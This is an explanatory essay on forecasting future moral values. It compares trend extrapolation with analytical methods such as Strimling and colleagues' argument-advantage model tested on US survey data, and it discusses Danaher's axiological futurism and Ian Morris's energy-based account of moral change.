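# Predicting the Morality of a Transformed Future: Extrapolation, If-Then Scenarios and Analysis

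## What does it mean to predict a transformed society's morality?

Predicting future morality means trying to say what later generations will think is right and wrong. The question arises because moral opinions change. Most societies once assumed that slaves and women ranked below property-owning men, and that view declined over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. *Axiological Futurism* (2021), by the philosopher John Danaher, gave the systematic study of such changes its name, which comes from "axiology", an account of what is good or bad. Prediction is hardest for a transformed future, in which technology has changed society so much that its agents, economy or institutions differ in kind from today's. Such a society might include software copies of human minds, and nobody has observed how its morals would develop.

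The main disagreement appears in a 2008 discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, under a post by the cryptographer Hal Finney on the morality of the future. Commenters argued about what anyone could know of the time after a "singularity", a point at which greater-than-human intelligence remakes the world. One commenter found most talk of that time inconsistent, since people call it unimaginable and then list its features. This commenter thought we can only extrapolate from today and add some if-then scenarios. Another commenter advised against extrapolating to that period at all. This commenter thought "unknowable" was too strong a word, but said the period was "not usefully knowable via extrapolation, only via analytical methods".

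Neither commenter defined these terms, and part of the argument is built into the word "singularity" in particular. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at it in print. In the passage, which is reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he likens the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Vinge wrote that the singularity already made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that science-fiction writers had begun to feel this.

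*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives a fuller definition, in which technology creates entities more intelligent than humans, so existing models of the world stop working and people have to throw them out. These entities might be computers, large networks together with their users, people closely joined to machines, or people with biologically improved brains. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity decades earlier, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essence of it.

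It is less clear how literally Vinge meant "unknowable". A biographical page from Elon University quotes him calling things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 1998 debate, the economist Robin Hanson reported that Vinge did not mean the word literally and had offered "qualitatively less understandable" instead. Analyzing the future beyond that point is possible only under the weaker reading.

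### Three methods and a doubt

Extrapolation means extending an observed trend, on the assumption that whatever produced it will continue. Finney did this himself in a passage that Hanson's *Info Has No Trend* quotes, imagining a future even more protective of powerless groups than the present, in which animal rights would expand, children's rights would grow, and people might come to see keeping pets as oppression. The forecaster need not know why the trend exists, much as some traders extend the pattern on a price chart without asking what moves the price. G. K. Chesterton mocked this method in 1904, describing prophets who took something going on in their time and said it would go on more and more until something extraordinary happened.

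An if-then scenario is a prediction that holds only on a stated condition. One example from the 2008 discussion was that the world after a singularity will have a Hobbesian morality if, and only if, that world is Hobbesian (Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all). This is hard to dispute, but mainly because the condition nearly contains the outcome. Another participant gave a better example, predicting that if artificial meat comes to match real meat in taste and price, the arguments against killing animals will become much stronger. Someone could check that change in food technology separately from its predicted effect on moral debate.

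An analytical method starts from a general theory of causes, incentives or selection and works out what should follow, whether or not any trend points that way. The commenter who recommended analysis had in mind the example of *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2004). The paper explores what unguided evolution might favour, and describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but still ends badly. Bostrom does not derive these scenarios by extending a trend in moral opinion.

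Analysis can also be much less ambitious. *Predicting Future Morality*, a short forum post, starts from Hanson's suggestion that moral attitudes have changed mostly because circumstances changed. The sexual revolution, for example, followed the contraceptive pill after a lag. If moral change usually happens in this order, a forecaster can set present attitudes aside and look for existing technologies whose moral consequences have not yet appeared.

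The methods overlap more than the 2008 exchange suggests. Bostrom's scenarios are conditional on evolution running unguided. Extrapolation is also conditional, since it assumes that the causes of a trend will persist, though people who extrapolate tend not to mention this. The main difference is that forecasters who extrapolate base their confidence on what has happened so far, while those who use analysis base it on a theory of why the outcome should follow.

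*Predicting what future people value*, an introduction to the field on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defends this research against the charge that it is a waste of time. The sceptical argument is that our descendants' values will be either similar to ours or impossible to predict. The post replies that values have changed throughout history, and that there is no reason to think the present generation is special enough for the change to stop with it. It adds that researchers have already made significant progress on predicting the differences.

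The point about history seems right, but the point about progress is weaker. When a reader asked what the progress was, the author named work by Hanson and Bostrom on how competition might select against compassion, but conceded that these could not be called successful predictions. Later in the thread, the author admitted to becoming more sympathetic to some version of the sceptic's position.

One way around the dilemma is to claim less. Danaher wants to map the broad range of paths that values could take rather than forecast them precisely, so that people can plan for several. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, likewise separates anticipating what might occur from predicting what will. This is sensible, but it doesn't help people plan unless it rules some possibilities out. Hopster therefore keeps only possibilities with some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism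 or a historical precedent.

### Will, should and do

Danaher distinguishes the descriptive question of how human values will change, or are likely to, from the normative question of how they should change. The two are easy to confuse, but a descriptive prediction does not imply that the people of the future will be right.

The law professor Ilya Somin illustrated the difference when he took up Finney's challenge to imagine the future condemning him. According to Hanson, Somin picked out animal rights, the death penalty and forced labour as areas where opinion might well turn against his own. He did not change his mind about forced labour, because public acceptance of it would be little evidence that it is right. The drift of opinion against the death penalty made him less certain, because he could see no self-interested reason for the shift. He was least confident about animals, since he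 likes to eat meat and suspected that this was biasing him.

So Somin could not work out what to believe from the forecast alone. He also needed a separate argument about why opinion was moving. Hanson drew a different lesson, that new information is not the main cause of a moral trend that people can foresee. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) outline eight responses to the likelihood that moral beliefs and practices will change again.

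People who forget the distinction tend to assume that the future will be an improved version of themselves. A useful corrective is the economist Tyler Cowen's question, in *On which issues will we become less moral?* (2010), about which practices now considered outrageous will make a comeback. His candidates included torture and the loss of privacy, which he thought were already becoming more acceptable in the United States, and he expected euthanasia to gain support as health care costs rose. One can think these forecasts likely and still be appalled by them. A reader commenting on *Predicting what future people value* compared the project to moral philosophy, on the hopeful assumption that future values would be wiser and better informed, but the author replied that the evolution of values does not optimise for wisdom.

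What people profess can also differ from what they do. Thomas Jefferson acknowledged the moral case against slavery but continued to own slaves. Practice can also change before belief does. Cheap artificial meat could end the slaughter of animals without changing anybody's opinion of them, and a later generation that didn't depend on slaughter for meat might then decide that it had been an atrocity. "Most people will think it wrong to eat animals" and "most people will not eat animals" are therefore separate predictions. A survey could test the first and sales figures the second, and either could come true without the other. Danaher reasonably defines moral change as change in people's beliefs, practices and attitudes and in what institutions promote. But a forecaster who does not say which of these a prediction concerns can too easily claim success afterwards.

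### What can change in a morality

Danaher briefly defines axiological futurism as the inquiry into how human values could change in the future. His formal definition uses the concept of "axiological possibility space", the full set of axiologies that human or post-human civilisations could have. The axiological futurist tries to describe that space and work out how a civilisation might move from one place in it to another.

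An axiology, on this account, has four parts:

1. a list of what is good and bad, with entries such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health;
2. a specification of who counts, that is, which beings are objects of moral concern;
3. the relations among these goods and beings, including which matter most and which goods are valuable only as a means to something else;
4. the attitude to take towards what is valuable, for example maximising it or protecting it.

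Danaher leaves the attitude out of his summary table and admits in a note that it may belong to deontology, the theory of right and wrong action. He concentrates on axiology because he thinks it drives deontology. For example, someone who does not believe that animals can benefit or suffer harm sees no direct moral question in how to treat them. Followers of Kant would say instead that principles of action come first and shape what people value. Danaher does not try to settle the matter, and a forecaster probably does not need an answer, provided that the forecast covers both rules and values where the two might differ.

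People can change an axiology by adding goods and bads to it or dropping them from it. As religion lost influence in industrial societies, people largely stopped counting sex before marriage and sex with contraception as bads. Another example, from Hopster, is bastardy, which English society moralised heavily until the early twentieth century and which now carries hardly any moral weight there. His example of an addition is sustainability, a value that people articulated clearly only in the last decades of the twentieth century.

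The circle of moral concern can also widen or narrow. In Danaher's view, it widened with the end of slavery and narrowed with the rise of fascism and nationalism.

People can also re-rank what already falls within their moral concern. Giving women the vote fits this description well, since women already received some moral concern but ranked below men. Danaher notes that both abolition and women's suffrage can be described either as widening the circle of moral concern or as making the ranking within it more equal. If these reforms widened the circle, they look like early steps in a series that could continue to animals and machines. They are weaker evidence for such a series if they mostly made human beings more equal in standing.

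Hopster thinks the scheme is too static. Danaher draws his candidate goods from existing work in philosophy, and Hopster objects that sustainability does not reduce to any of them. Values also change their meaning while keeping their name, as privacy did when it went from a physical notion to one about information. Danaher has a partial defence, since his list begins with "things like" and ends with "and so on", and he says that people can stay committed to justice while their conception of it changes. Still, the criticism is especially strong for a transformed future. A forecaster in 1900 who worked from the values of the time would have missed sustainability, and one who works from today's values would presumably miss whatever a very different society came to care about. The idea of a circle of concern may also need revision. It assumes that we can tell where one moral subject stops and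 the next begins, and Vinge expected minds after the singularity to copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Why anyone wants such predictions

Finney's own reason was self-criticism. People can easily believe in moral progress when they are judging their ancestors. Someone who accepts that their own practices may seem savage to later people, and can still make the case for progress, is less likely to be motivated by self-satisfaction.

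Danaher's reasons are more practical. If present morality is mistaken, it would help to see improvements coming. American judges, for example, have sometimes based constitutional rulings partly on a wish to be on the right side of history. Someone who is sure that present morality is correct should be just as curious about how it might change, in order to protect it. Danaher also complains that people who study the future often assume enormous technological change but almost no change in values, and so judge their grandchildren's world by standards the grandchildren may not share.

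How much it is worth trying to influence the very long run depends largely on what later generations value. *Predicting what future people value* argues this on the grounds that humanity may settle space and create astronomical quantities of things, and what those things are will depend heavily on what its successors want. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, takes up the related worry that most people may not aim at the good at all. One of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise*, reports that surprisingly many readers of the drafts held a very optimistic descriptive view about future values. They predicted that under the right conditions even a dictator would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and mostly bring it about.

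Other people want to shape future morality. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) points out that some moral goals, such as ending racism or dealing with the injustices of climate change, take several generations to achieve, so people who hold them need their descendants to hold them too. She says people today cannot decide exactly what their descendants will believe, but they could influence it.

This makes the forecaster's job harder, because publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Danaher's example is the prediction of a "post-privacy" society. People who like the idea can cite the prediction when arguing for new laws and norms, while people who hate it can organise against them. He replies that every study of the human future has this problem and that it is no reason to stop. But it does make old forecasts harder to score, since a prediction of moral change may have failed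 only because enough people believed it and resisted the change.

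## How well do past trends predict moral change?

Forecasts of US moral opinion a few years ahead are easier to check than forecasts of the next century's morals, which nobody can score yet. The General Social Survey provides good data for checking them because its interviewers have asked Americans the same questions about abortion, free speech, the death penalty and many other issues since the 1970s. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used these data to compare three forecasting methods. The no-change forecast keeps opinion where it is, the trend forecast extends each issue's past trend, and the argument forecast estimates the speed of change from the arguments available to each side. The argument forecast is close to what the 2008 commenter called an analytical method, so the comparison is a small test of analysis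 against extrapolation, though only over short periods and in an ordinary society.

### Three forecasts of one opinion

All three methods start from an opinion's popularity, written $y$, as a share between 0 and 1. A forecaster who extends a trend in plain percentage points will sooner or later predict that 110% of people agree. To prevent this, Strimling and colleagues work with the log-odds, or logit:

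$$\text{logit}(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

Support of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Equal steps on this scale are large changes in support near 50% and small ones near 100%, and no number of steps reaches 100%.

The no-change forecast treats every movement in opinion as random, so the best guess for a later date is the latest figure. If $T$ is the date of the last survey and $\tau$ is the time ahead, then

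$$\hat y_{T+\tau} = y_T$$

The trend forecast assumes that something pushes opinion $i$ steadily in one direction. At each step the logit changes by a constant drift $c_i$ plus a random error:

$$\text{logit}(y_{i,t}) = \text{logit}(y_{i,t-1}) + c_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The forecaster estimates $c_i$ from past surveys on that issue and extends the line:

$$\hat y_{i,T+\tau} = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\text{logit}(y_{i,T}) + c_i\,\tau\right)$$

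The argument forecast uses the same formula but gets the drift from a different place:

$$c_i = \alpha + \beta\,AA_i$$

Here $AA_i$ is the opinion's argument advantage, which is how much better people can justify it than its opposite by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. The researchers fit one line to the past trends of all the issues, so the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every issue. In their tests, $\alpha$ was almost zero and $\beta$ was 0.22 to 0.24, whichever year they started from. So an opinion with no advantage should stay roughly where it is, and one with twice another's advantage should drift about twice as fast.

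The argument forecast therefore still involves some extrapolation. The forecaster has to estimate from old trends how fast an advantage of a given size moves opinion, and then assume that the rate will hold, but can mostly ignore the history of the particular issue. That may help, because a trend fitted to a few noisy surveys is often a poor estimate, and pooling dozens of issues averages out some of the noise. Pooling helps only if argument advantage is correlated with the drift in opinion, though.

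### How arguments could move a whole population

To measure argument advantage, the researchers ask participants a yes-or-no moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for convicted murderers. Participants then read a list of generic arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and tick those that justify their own answer. They also tick those they would expect their opponents to use. The researchers count only the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. For each one, they take the share of participants who ticked it in support of an opinion and subtract the share who ticked it in support of the opposite opinion. The argument advantage is the average of these differences and can range from −1 to 1. Suppose 40% of participants tick the argument about rights in favour of gay marriage and 10% tick it against. The difference for that argument is 0.30.

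People who disagree about an issue give nearly the same scores, as do men and women, and young and old. Opponents can give similar scores because participants only have to say which reasons each side would give, not which side is right.

Counting only these arguments is based on moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling first set out in 2015. The theory borrows from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. In surveys, conservatives tend to rate authority, loyalty and purity as about as relevant as harm and fairness, while liberals give the first three much less weight. An appeal to fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, including people who would not be persuaded by an appeal to purity.

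Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, turn this into a model. A share $q$ of the population is liberal and the rest is conservative. At each step a person has a small probability $d$ of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If the two disagree, a conservative listener switches with probability $s$, whichever side the argument favours. A liberal listener switches to the advantaged opinion with probability $s$, but away from it with a probability of only $(1-a)s$, where $a$ is the size of the advantage. Let $L$ and $C$ be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and let $p = qL + (1-q)C$ be its share in the whole population. The changes at each step are then

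$$\Delta L = ds\left[(1-L)\,p - (1-a)\,L\,(1-p)\right]$$

$$\Delta C = ds\,q\,(L - C)$$

The equation for liberals subtracts converts lost from converts gained. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, so their shifts depend on how often they hear each one, and they move towards the liberals at a speed proportional to the gap between the two groups. If everyone starts at 50%, conservatives do not move at first. Liberals begin to shift because they are easier to talk into the advantaged opinion than out of it, and conservatives then follow because the mix of arguments they hear has changed.

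The model also gives a reason to use the logit scale. In a population of only liberals, the first equation reduces to logistic growth, $dsa\,L(1-L)$, which for small steps is a straight line on the logit scale with slope $dsa$. With conservatives in the population, the rise is slower and comes in two waves. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) describes an S-shaped curve among liberals and a similar but later one among conservatives, so the two sides first move apart and then come together. Baldassarri and Park found a similar pattern in American data. They report that both parties were adopting progressive views on moral issues, Republicans more slowly, and that people could easily mistake this for polarisation (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization*, 2019).

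The assumption about who can persuade whom has some experimental support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked 375 Americans to rate nine moral stances from −100 to 100, then again about a week later. Before the second rating, some read a short argument for each stance based on harm or fairness, some read one based on loyalty, authority or purity, and some read nothing.

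Agreement fell by about three points among people who read nothing. Harm and fairness arguments raised it by nearly six points among both liberals and conservatives. The other arguments raised it by 4.5 points among conservatives but had no positive effect on liberals. These results fit the theory, but the effects are small. The researchers measured them immediately after people read the arguments, so nobody knows whether they lasted. Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results.

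### The forecasts against the surveys

Strimling and colleagues first forecast 63 opinions for 2018 using only the data available in 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016. They then used the 2018 data to predict the results of the next survey before it took place. The table gives each method's mean squared error in squared percentage points, where lower is better.

| Forecast | No change | Trend | Argument advantage |
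|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2018 to 2021, all 60 opinions | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 opinions | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

Taking square roots converts these figures to percentage points. Over the eight years from 2010, the typical error was 6.7 percentage points for the no-change forecast, 5.3 for the trend forecast and 4.5 for the argument forecast. Past trends therefore helped predict the future, and knowing the arguments improved the predictions further.

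However, nobody could have made the argument-based forecast in 2010, because researchers measured the argument advantages only years later. If a change in opinion also changes which reasons people associate with each side, the forecast used some information about the outcome it was meant to predict. The agreement between supporters and opponents makes this less likely, but Strimling and colleagues acknowledge in their later study that no one has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time.

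The 2021 test avoids this problem because the researchers registered their predictions and scoring rule before the data came out. Under that rule, the main criterion for success was beating the no-change forecast. The pandemic then delayed the survey by a year and forced a switch from face-to-face interviews to a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The researchers adjusted the trend and argument forecasts for the extra year and scored the 60 opinions that the survey covered.

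The researchers met their own criterion for success, but the typical error was 5.4 points, only slightly better than the 5.7 points from assuming that nothing would change. The argument forecast and the trend forecast tied on squared error, but the argument forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of items, compared with 60% for the trend forecast and 50% for guessing. The argument forecast explained only 13% of the variation in how far opinions moved, although measurement error in the surveys would lower that figure for any method.

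The researchers had not preregistered the analysis in the last row of the table. They noticed especially large errors on 14 questions about the police, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. They connected these questions with two political shocks, the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without them, the argument forecast beat the trend forecast, got the direction right 76% of the time and explained 39% of the variation.

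The explanation is plausible, and other researchers had already recorded a shift in opinion about the police after the protests. Still, leaving out the worst misses will improve almost anyone's score. The argument forecast improved by more than the trend forecast, which is more interesting because leaving out those misses did not guarantee it. But a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which 14 questions to leave out, and someone forecasting a transformed future would be in a much worse position.

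Strimling and colleagues also published predictions for 102 opinions up to 2030, and they expected the argument forecast to be noticeably more accurate than the trend forecast from 2022 onwards. Nobody appears to have published a score for the 2022 or 2024 waves of the survey, though those waves offer the best available test of whether a theory of moral change predicts better than extending the trend.

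### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends for 35 American policy questions. In 2025, Strimling and colleagues tested the theory outside the United States. They used international surveys on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, with some surveys going back to the 1980s, and asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments applied to which side. The Greek and American scores were almost identical.

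Across all the data, argument advantage correlated with the global rate of change in opinion at $r = 0.63$ (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83), which accounted for about 40% of the variation between issues. In the two smaller data sets the researchers had chosen in advance, the correlations were 0.87 over ten issues and 0.54 over fifteen. Opinion also moved faster towards the side with the argument advantage in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity.

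The same study includes a simple test of extrapolation. For 25 issues, the researchers could estimate rates of change for both an earlier and a later period, and the two sets of rates correlated at 0.66. Issues that had been moving quickly in one direction generally kept doing so. This is good evidence that moral trends persist for a decade or two, and it doesn't assume anything about their causes.

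The study's theory also clearly failed to predict the change in attitudes to immigrants' rights. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens (an advantage of 0.47, larger than that for accepting divorce), yet support for equal rights fell. The researchers suggest this happened because the number of migrants had grown and people had come to worry about the economic and social consequences. They note that the theory does not consider changing realities. This seriously limits its use for predicting the morality of a transformed future, where realities would change a great deal. The theory fits some other data poorly too. For example, the same kinds of argument clearly count against parents beating their children, but acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 countries with data.

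It is also hard to tell which half of the theory explains the trends. Support from authority, loyalty and purity arguments correlated with change at −0.65, about as strongly as support from the other arguments did in the opposite direction. Opinions may spread because people can defend them by appeals to fairness. Or appeals to tradition and authority may have become less persuasive for some other reason, such as the rising prosperity emphasised in the post-materialist thesis, and opinions that depend on them may have declined as a result. Both accounts fit the trends of the last forty years, but they could lead to different forecasts if prosperity stopped rising.

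### The reversal after 2022

Both methods should do best at predicting acceptance of homosexuality. In the 94-society study, it was the issue on which opinion changed fastest and the one with the largest argument advantage. In the 2021 test, the argument forecast had a squared error of 3.7 on this theme, against 14.9 for a forecast of no change.

Each May, the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, but was 64% in each of the next three years and 62% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The margin of error is about five points and the wording changed a few times before 2009, so a single reading is weak evidence of change. But four low readings in a row are hard to attribute to chance, and support for legal same-sex marriage has also fallen, from 71% to 65%.

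The table shows what extrapolation would have predicted for 2026, when the true figure was 62%. Each prediction comes from drawing a straight line on the logit scale from the 2001 figure to the figure in a later starting year, and extending it to 2026.

| Starting year | No-change forecast for 2026 | Trend forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 48% | 68% |
| 2016 | 60% | 72% |
| 2022 | 71% | 76% |

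In 2008, extending the trend would have given a much better forecast than assuming no change. By 2016 it no longer did. A forecast made from 2022 misses by 14 points if it extends the trend and by nine if it assumes no change. Starting from 2022 is a little unfair to extrapolation because that was the peak, but starting from 2016 is not. Nothing in the rising part of the series showed when extrapolation would stop working for this issue.

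The details fit moral argument theory particularly poorly. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who find gay or lesbian relations acceptable fell 21 points after 2022, to 35%, while the share of Democrats hardly changed and stood at 81%. In the model, conservatives move towards the liberal position whenever liberals are ahead, and move faster when the gap is wider, but Republicans moved away from that position despite a wide gap.

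Party is not the same as ideology, and some of the more tolerant Republicans may have left the party, which would lower its average without anybody changing their mind. But the national figure also fell, and people switching parties cannot explain that.

A defender of the theory can reply that it is meant to describe only long-run change. Gallup notes that the decline came while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes, and under the theory such campaigns are temporary disturbances. Acceptance is also still far above its 2001 level. The reply may be right, but it needs some limit on how long a disturbance can last, because otherwise no reversal could count against the theory.

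Other data suggest that the change is broader than one issue. Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes to social groups, has collected millions of results since 2007. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, checked their forecasts from the 2007–2016 trends against the results for 2017–2020. Despite Donald Trump's first presidency and large social movements, attitudes mostly followed the forecasts, and bias kept falling on most measures. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, repeated the exercise for 2021–2024. The forecast declines did not happen, and bias rose at least slightly on every measure.

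Some of the percentage increases in that study sound alarming but start from very small numbers. A 79% rise in self-reported racial bias, for instance, was a shift of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. Most of the monthly results also stayed within the forecasts' 95% intervals. It is safer to say that the long decline in bias stopped than that Americans became much more prejudiced.

Even so, the trend forecasts had larger errors than a simple no-change benchmark in six of the twelve series the researchers could check. The youngest respondents, whose bias had been falling fastest, now showed some of the largest increases in bias. This weakens the common expectation that moral trends will continue because the young will replace the old. But in Gallup's 2026 poll, adults under 35 were still more accepting of gay relations than those over 55, by 81% to 48%.

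The pollster Frank Newport reviewed a quarter-century of such questions in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*. He found that most of the liberalising trends had levelled off or reversed, including those on divorce, sex outside marriage and pornography. He does not know whether the change is temporary, and he says researchers don't fully understand why people change their minds about moral issues.

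### Extending the line for a century

The longest of these forecasts looks only 18 years ahead, and people who ask about a transformed future usually have much longer periods in mind. Strimling and colleagues put the global rate of change for the opinion that homosexuality is justifiable at about 0.65 log-odds per decade, which means that the odds of someone holding it nearly double every ten years ($e^{0.65} \approx 1.9$). Suppose that half of a population holds the opinion today. Its logit is 0, so after one decade it is 0.65, and

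$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.65}} \approx 0.66$$

Support reaches 66% after ten years, 79% after twenty and 88% after thirty. After a hundred years the logit is 6.5 and support is 99.8%.

The ten-year figure is reasonable, though the American reversal shows that it could easily be wrong. The hundred-year figure looks just as precise but depends on more assumptions. One is that a rate estimated from about four decades of surveys will hold for a century. Another is that the last few opponents will be as easy to persuade as the people who changed their minds early on. They might instead belong to close-knit communities that rarely hear the arguments, or that have more children than everyone else. A third is that the question will still mean the same thing to the people who answer it.

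Small changes to these assumptions greatly affect the result. If support grows at 0.65 per decade for thirty years and then falls at the same rate for seventy, it ends the century at 7%.

Strimling and colleagues argue that their method should do better over long periods than over short ones, and on their assumptions this is correct. Random shocks partly cancel out, so their accumulated effect grows only with the square root of time, while the effect of a constant drift grows in proportion to time. In their illustration, the drift is 0.03 per step and the shocks have a variance of 0.019, so the total drift equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise after about 21 steps and exceeds it by a growing margin after that. But this result depends on the drift being constant. If the drift can change, it has more opportunities to do so over a long forecast, and the advantage of a long horizon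 disappears.

Statistical models that allow for more kinds of change give much less confident forecasts. When Charlesworth and colleagues updated their forecasts with data up to 2024, the 95% interval for self-reported bias against gay people ranged from the bias already being gone to it doubling in about 27 years. An interval that wide rules out very little, but it is probably a fairer picture of what we can learn from the trend than 99.8% is.

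Short series are even less reliable. In the General Social Survey (*homosex* page), about 11% of those interviewed in 1973 said sex between two adults of the same sex was not wrong at all, compared with 15% in 1976 and 14% in 1980. A forecaster in 1980 who drew a line from the 1973 figure and extended it to 2020 would have predicted 49%, while one who started from 1976 would have predicted 6%.

### Issues that nobody has polled

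A trend forecast needs at least two measurements of the same opinion. Gallup first asked in 2021 whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, so there was no trend to extend before then. The share of respondents who say it is acceptable has since fallen from 46% to 38%, but that trend covers only five years.

People who extrapolate usually get around this by moving up to a more general trend, as Finney did when he reasoned from growing protection of the powerless to animal rights. But a general trend may not hold on every individual question. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who find medical testing on animals acceptable fell from almost two-thirds in 2001 to a little under half in 2025. Over the same period, acceptance of wearing fur stayed at about six in ten, and young adults have become the age group most accepting of it. A forecaster who knew only that concern for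 animals was growing would have wrongly expected acceptance of fur to fall too.

The argument forecast does better here, since it needs no history for the particular issue. Five of the 102 opinions in the 2022 predictions had no usable trend, but Strimling and colleagues could still forecast them using argument advantages. A Swedish-language guide from the Institute for Futures Studies, where these researchers work, recommends the same approach for building scenarios about values that have no historical data.

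Predicting moral change from argument advantage still requires someone to think of the question, a survey of how many people hold the opinion now, and participants who understand the issue well enough to say which arguments apply. Participants can do this for the death penalty or gay marriage because they have heard both sides many times. If researchers asked today whether it is wrong to delete a software copy of a person, participants would first have to guess whether a copy can be harmed, and the argument advantage would depend largely on that guess.

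## What caused earlier moral change, and will those causes last?

A forecaster who knows what caused past changes in moral opinion can ask whether that cause will continue, which a trend line cannot show. Danaher divides the possible causes into intellectual and material drivers. Intellectual drivers change how people think about their values, as when someone points out an inconsistency or an admired person sets an example. Material drivers change the conditions people live in, usually through new technology. Moral argument theory relies on an intellectual driver, and it seems to have failed on immigrants' rights because material conditions changed.

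Danaher doubts that any moral change is caused by ideas alone or by material drivers alone, since ideas lead people to build technologies, which then change what people value. Still, several theories attribute moral change mainly to material drivers.

### Foraging, farming and fossil fuels

The most ambitious of these theories comes from the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He begins with a story from 1982, when he joined an excavation in a Greek village. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the students were shocked and the old man wasn't because their societies had developed around different ways of getting energy.

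He compares foragers, who hunt and gather wild food; farmers, who live off domesticated plants and animals; and users of fossil fuels. The table shows the typical values he finds in each group. The figures for energy and inequality come from Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The rough chances of dying by violence come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Review foragers farmers and fossil fuels*. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

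| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | about 5,000 kcal | up to 30,000 kcal | over 230,000 kcal (the West in the 1970s) |
| Political hierarchy | strong dislike | wide acceptance | dislike |
| Wealth inequality | strong dislike (Gini about 0.25) | wide acceptance (about 0.48) | tolerance within limits (0.25 to 0.35 seems sustainable) |
| Male dominance | mild | strong | dislike |
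| Violence between people | acceptable in some disputes | less acceptable | hardly ever acceptable |
| Chance of dying by violence | about 10% | about 5% | 0.7% |

Morris argues that more energy supports more people living closer together, and that they need a different social organisation. Societies then try out different values, and those whose values suit the new organisation grow richer, win wars or attract imitators. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris said that energy sets what people gain or lose from their choices but does not determine what kind of society they have, and that they learn which choices work by making them.

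The change from foraging to farming illustrates this. Foragers move too often to pile up possessions, and anyone who is bullied can leave. Farmers stay in one place and need roads, ports and irrigation, and historically the societies that organised these from the top down did best. Farming societies also needed labour for big estates and building projects, but people with enough land preferred to work it themselves, so employers often forced people to work for them.

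Farming also changed women's lives. They went from having a little over four live births each to nearly seven, and they had grain to thresh and grind. Men with land to leave wanted to be sure their heirs were their own children, so they became much stricter about female fidelity. In time people came to see all this as right. Foragers had thought fairness meant treating everyone the same, but farmers thought it meant treating people according to their station.

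Fossil fuels changed the incentives again. Factory wages attracted free workers, and slaves could buy few of the goods that factories made. By the end of the nineteenth century, Britons who defended slavery were starting to look like crackpots. Work also depended less on muscle, families had fewer children, and a country that let women work outside the home could roughly double its labour force. Morris argues that countries prospered by giving more people a say and a chance to earn.

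### What a forecaster in 1700 would have expected

In 1700, the past was a poor guide to the moral opinions of 2000. For about 5,000 years, almost every farming society had accepted forced labour, kings and the authority of husbands over wives. Someone who forecast no change would have expected people in 2000 to accept all three. Extending the trend would have been worse, if anything, because societies had become more hierarchical as they grew from small bands into large kingdoms.

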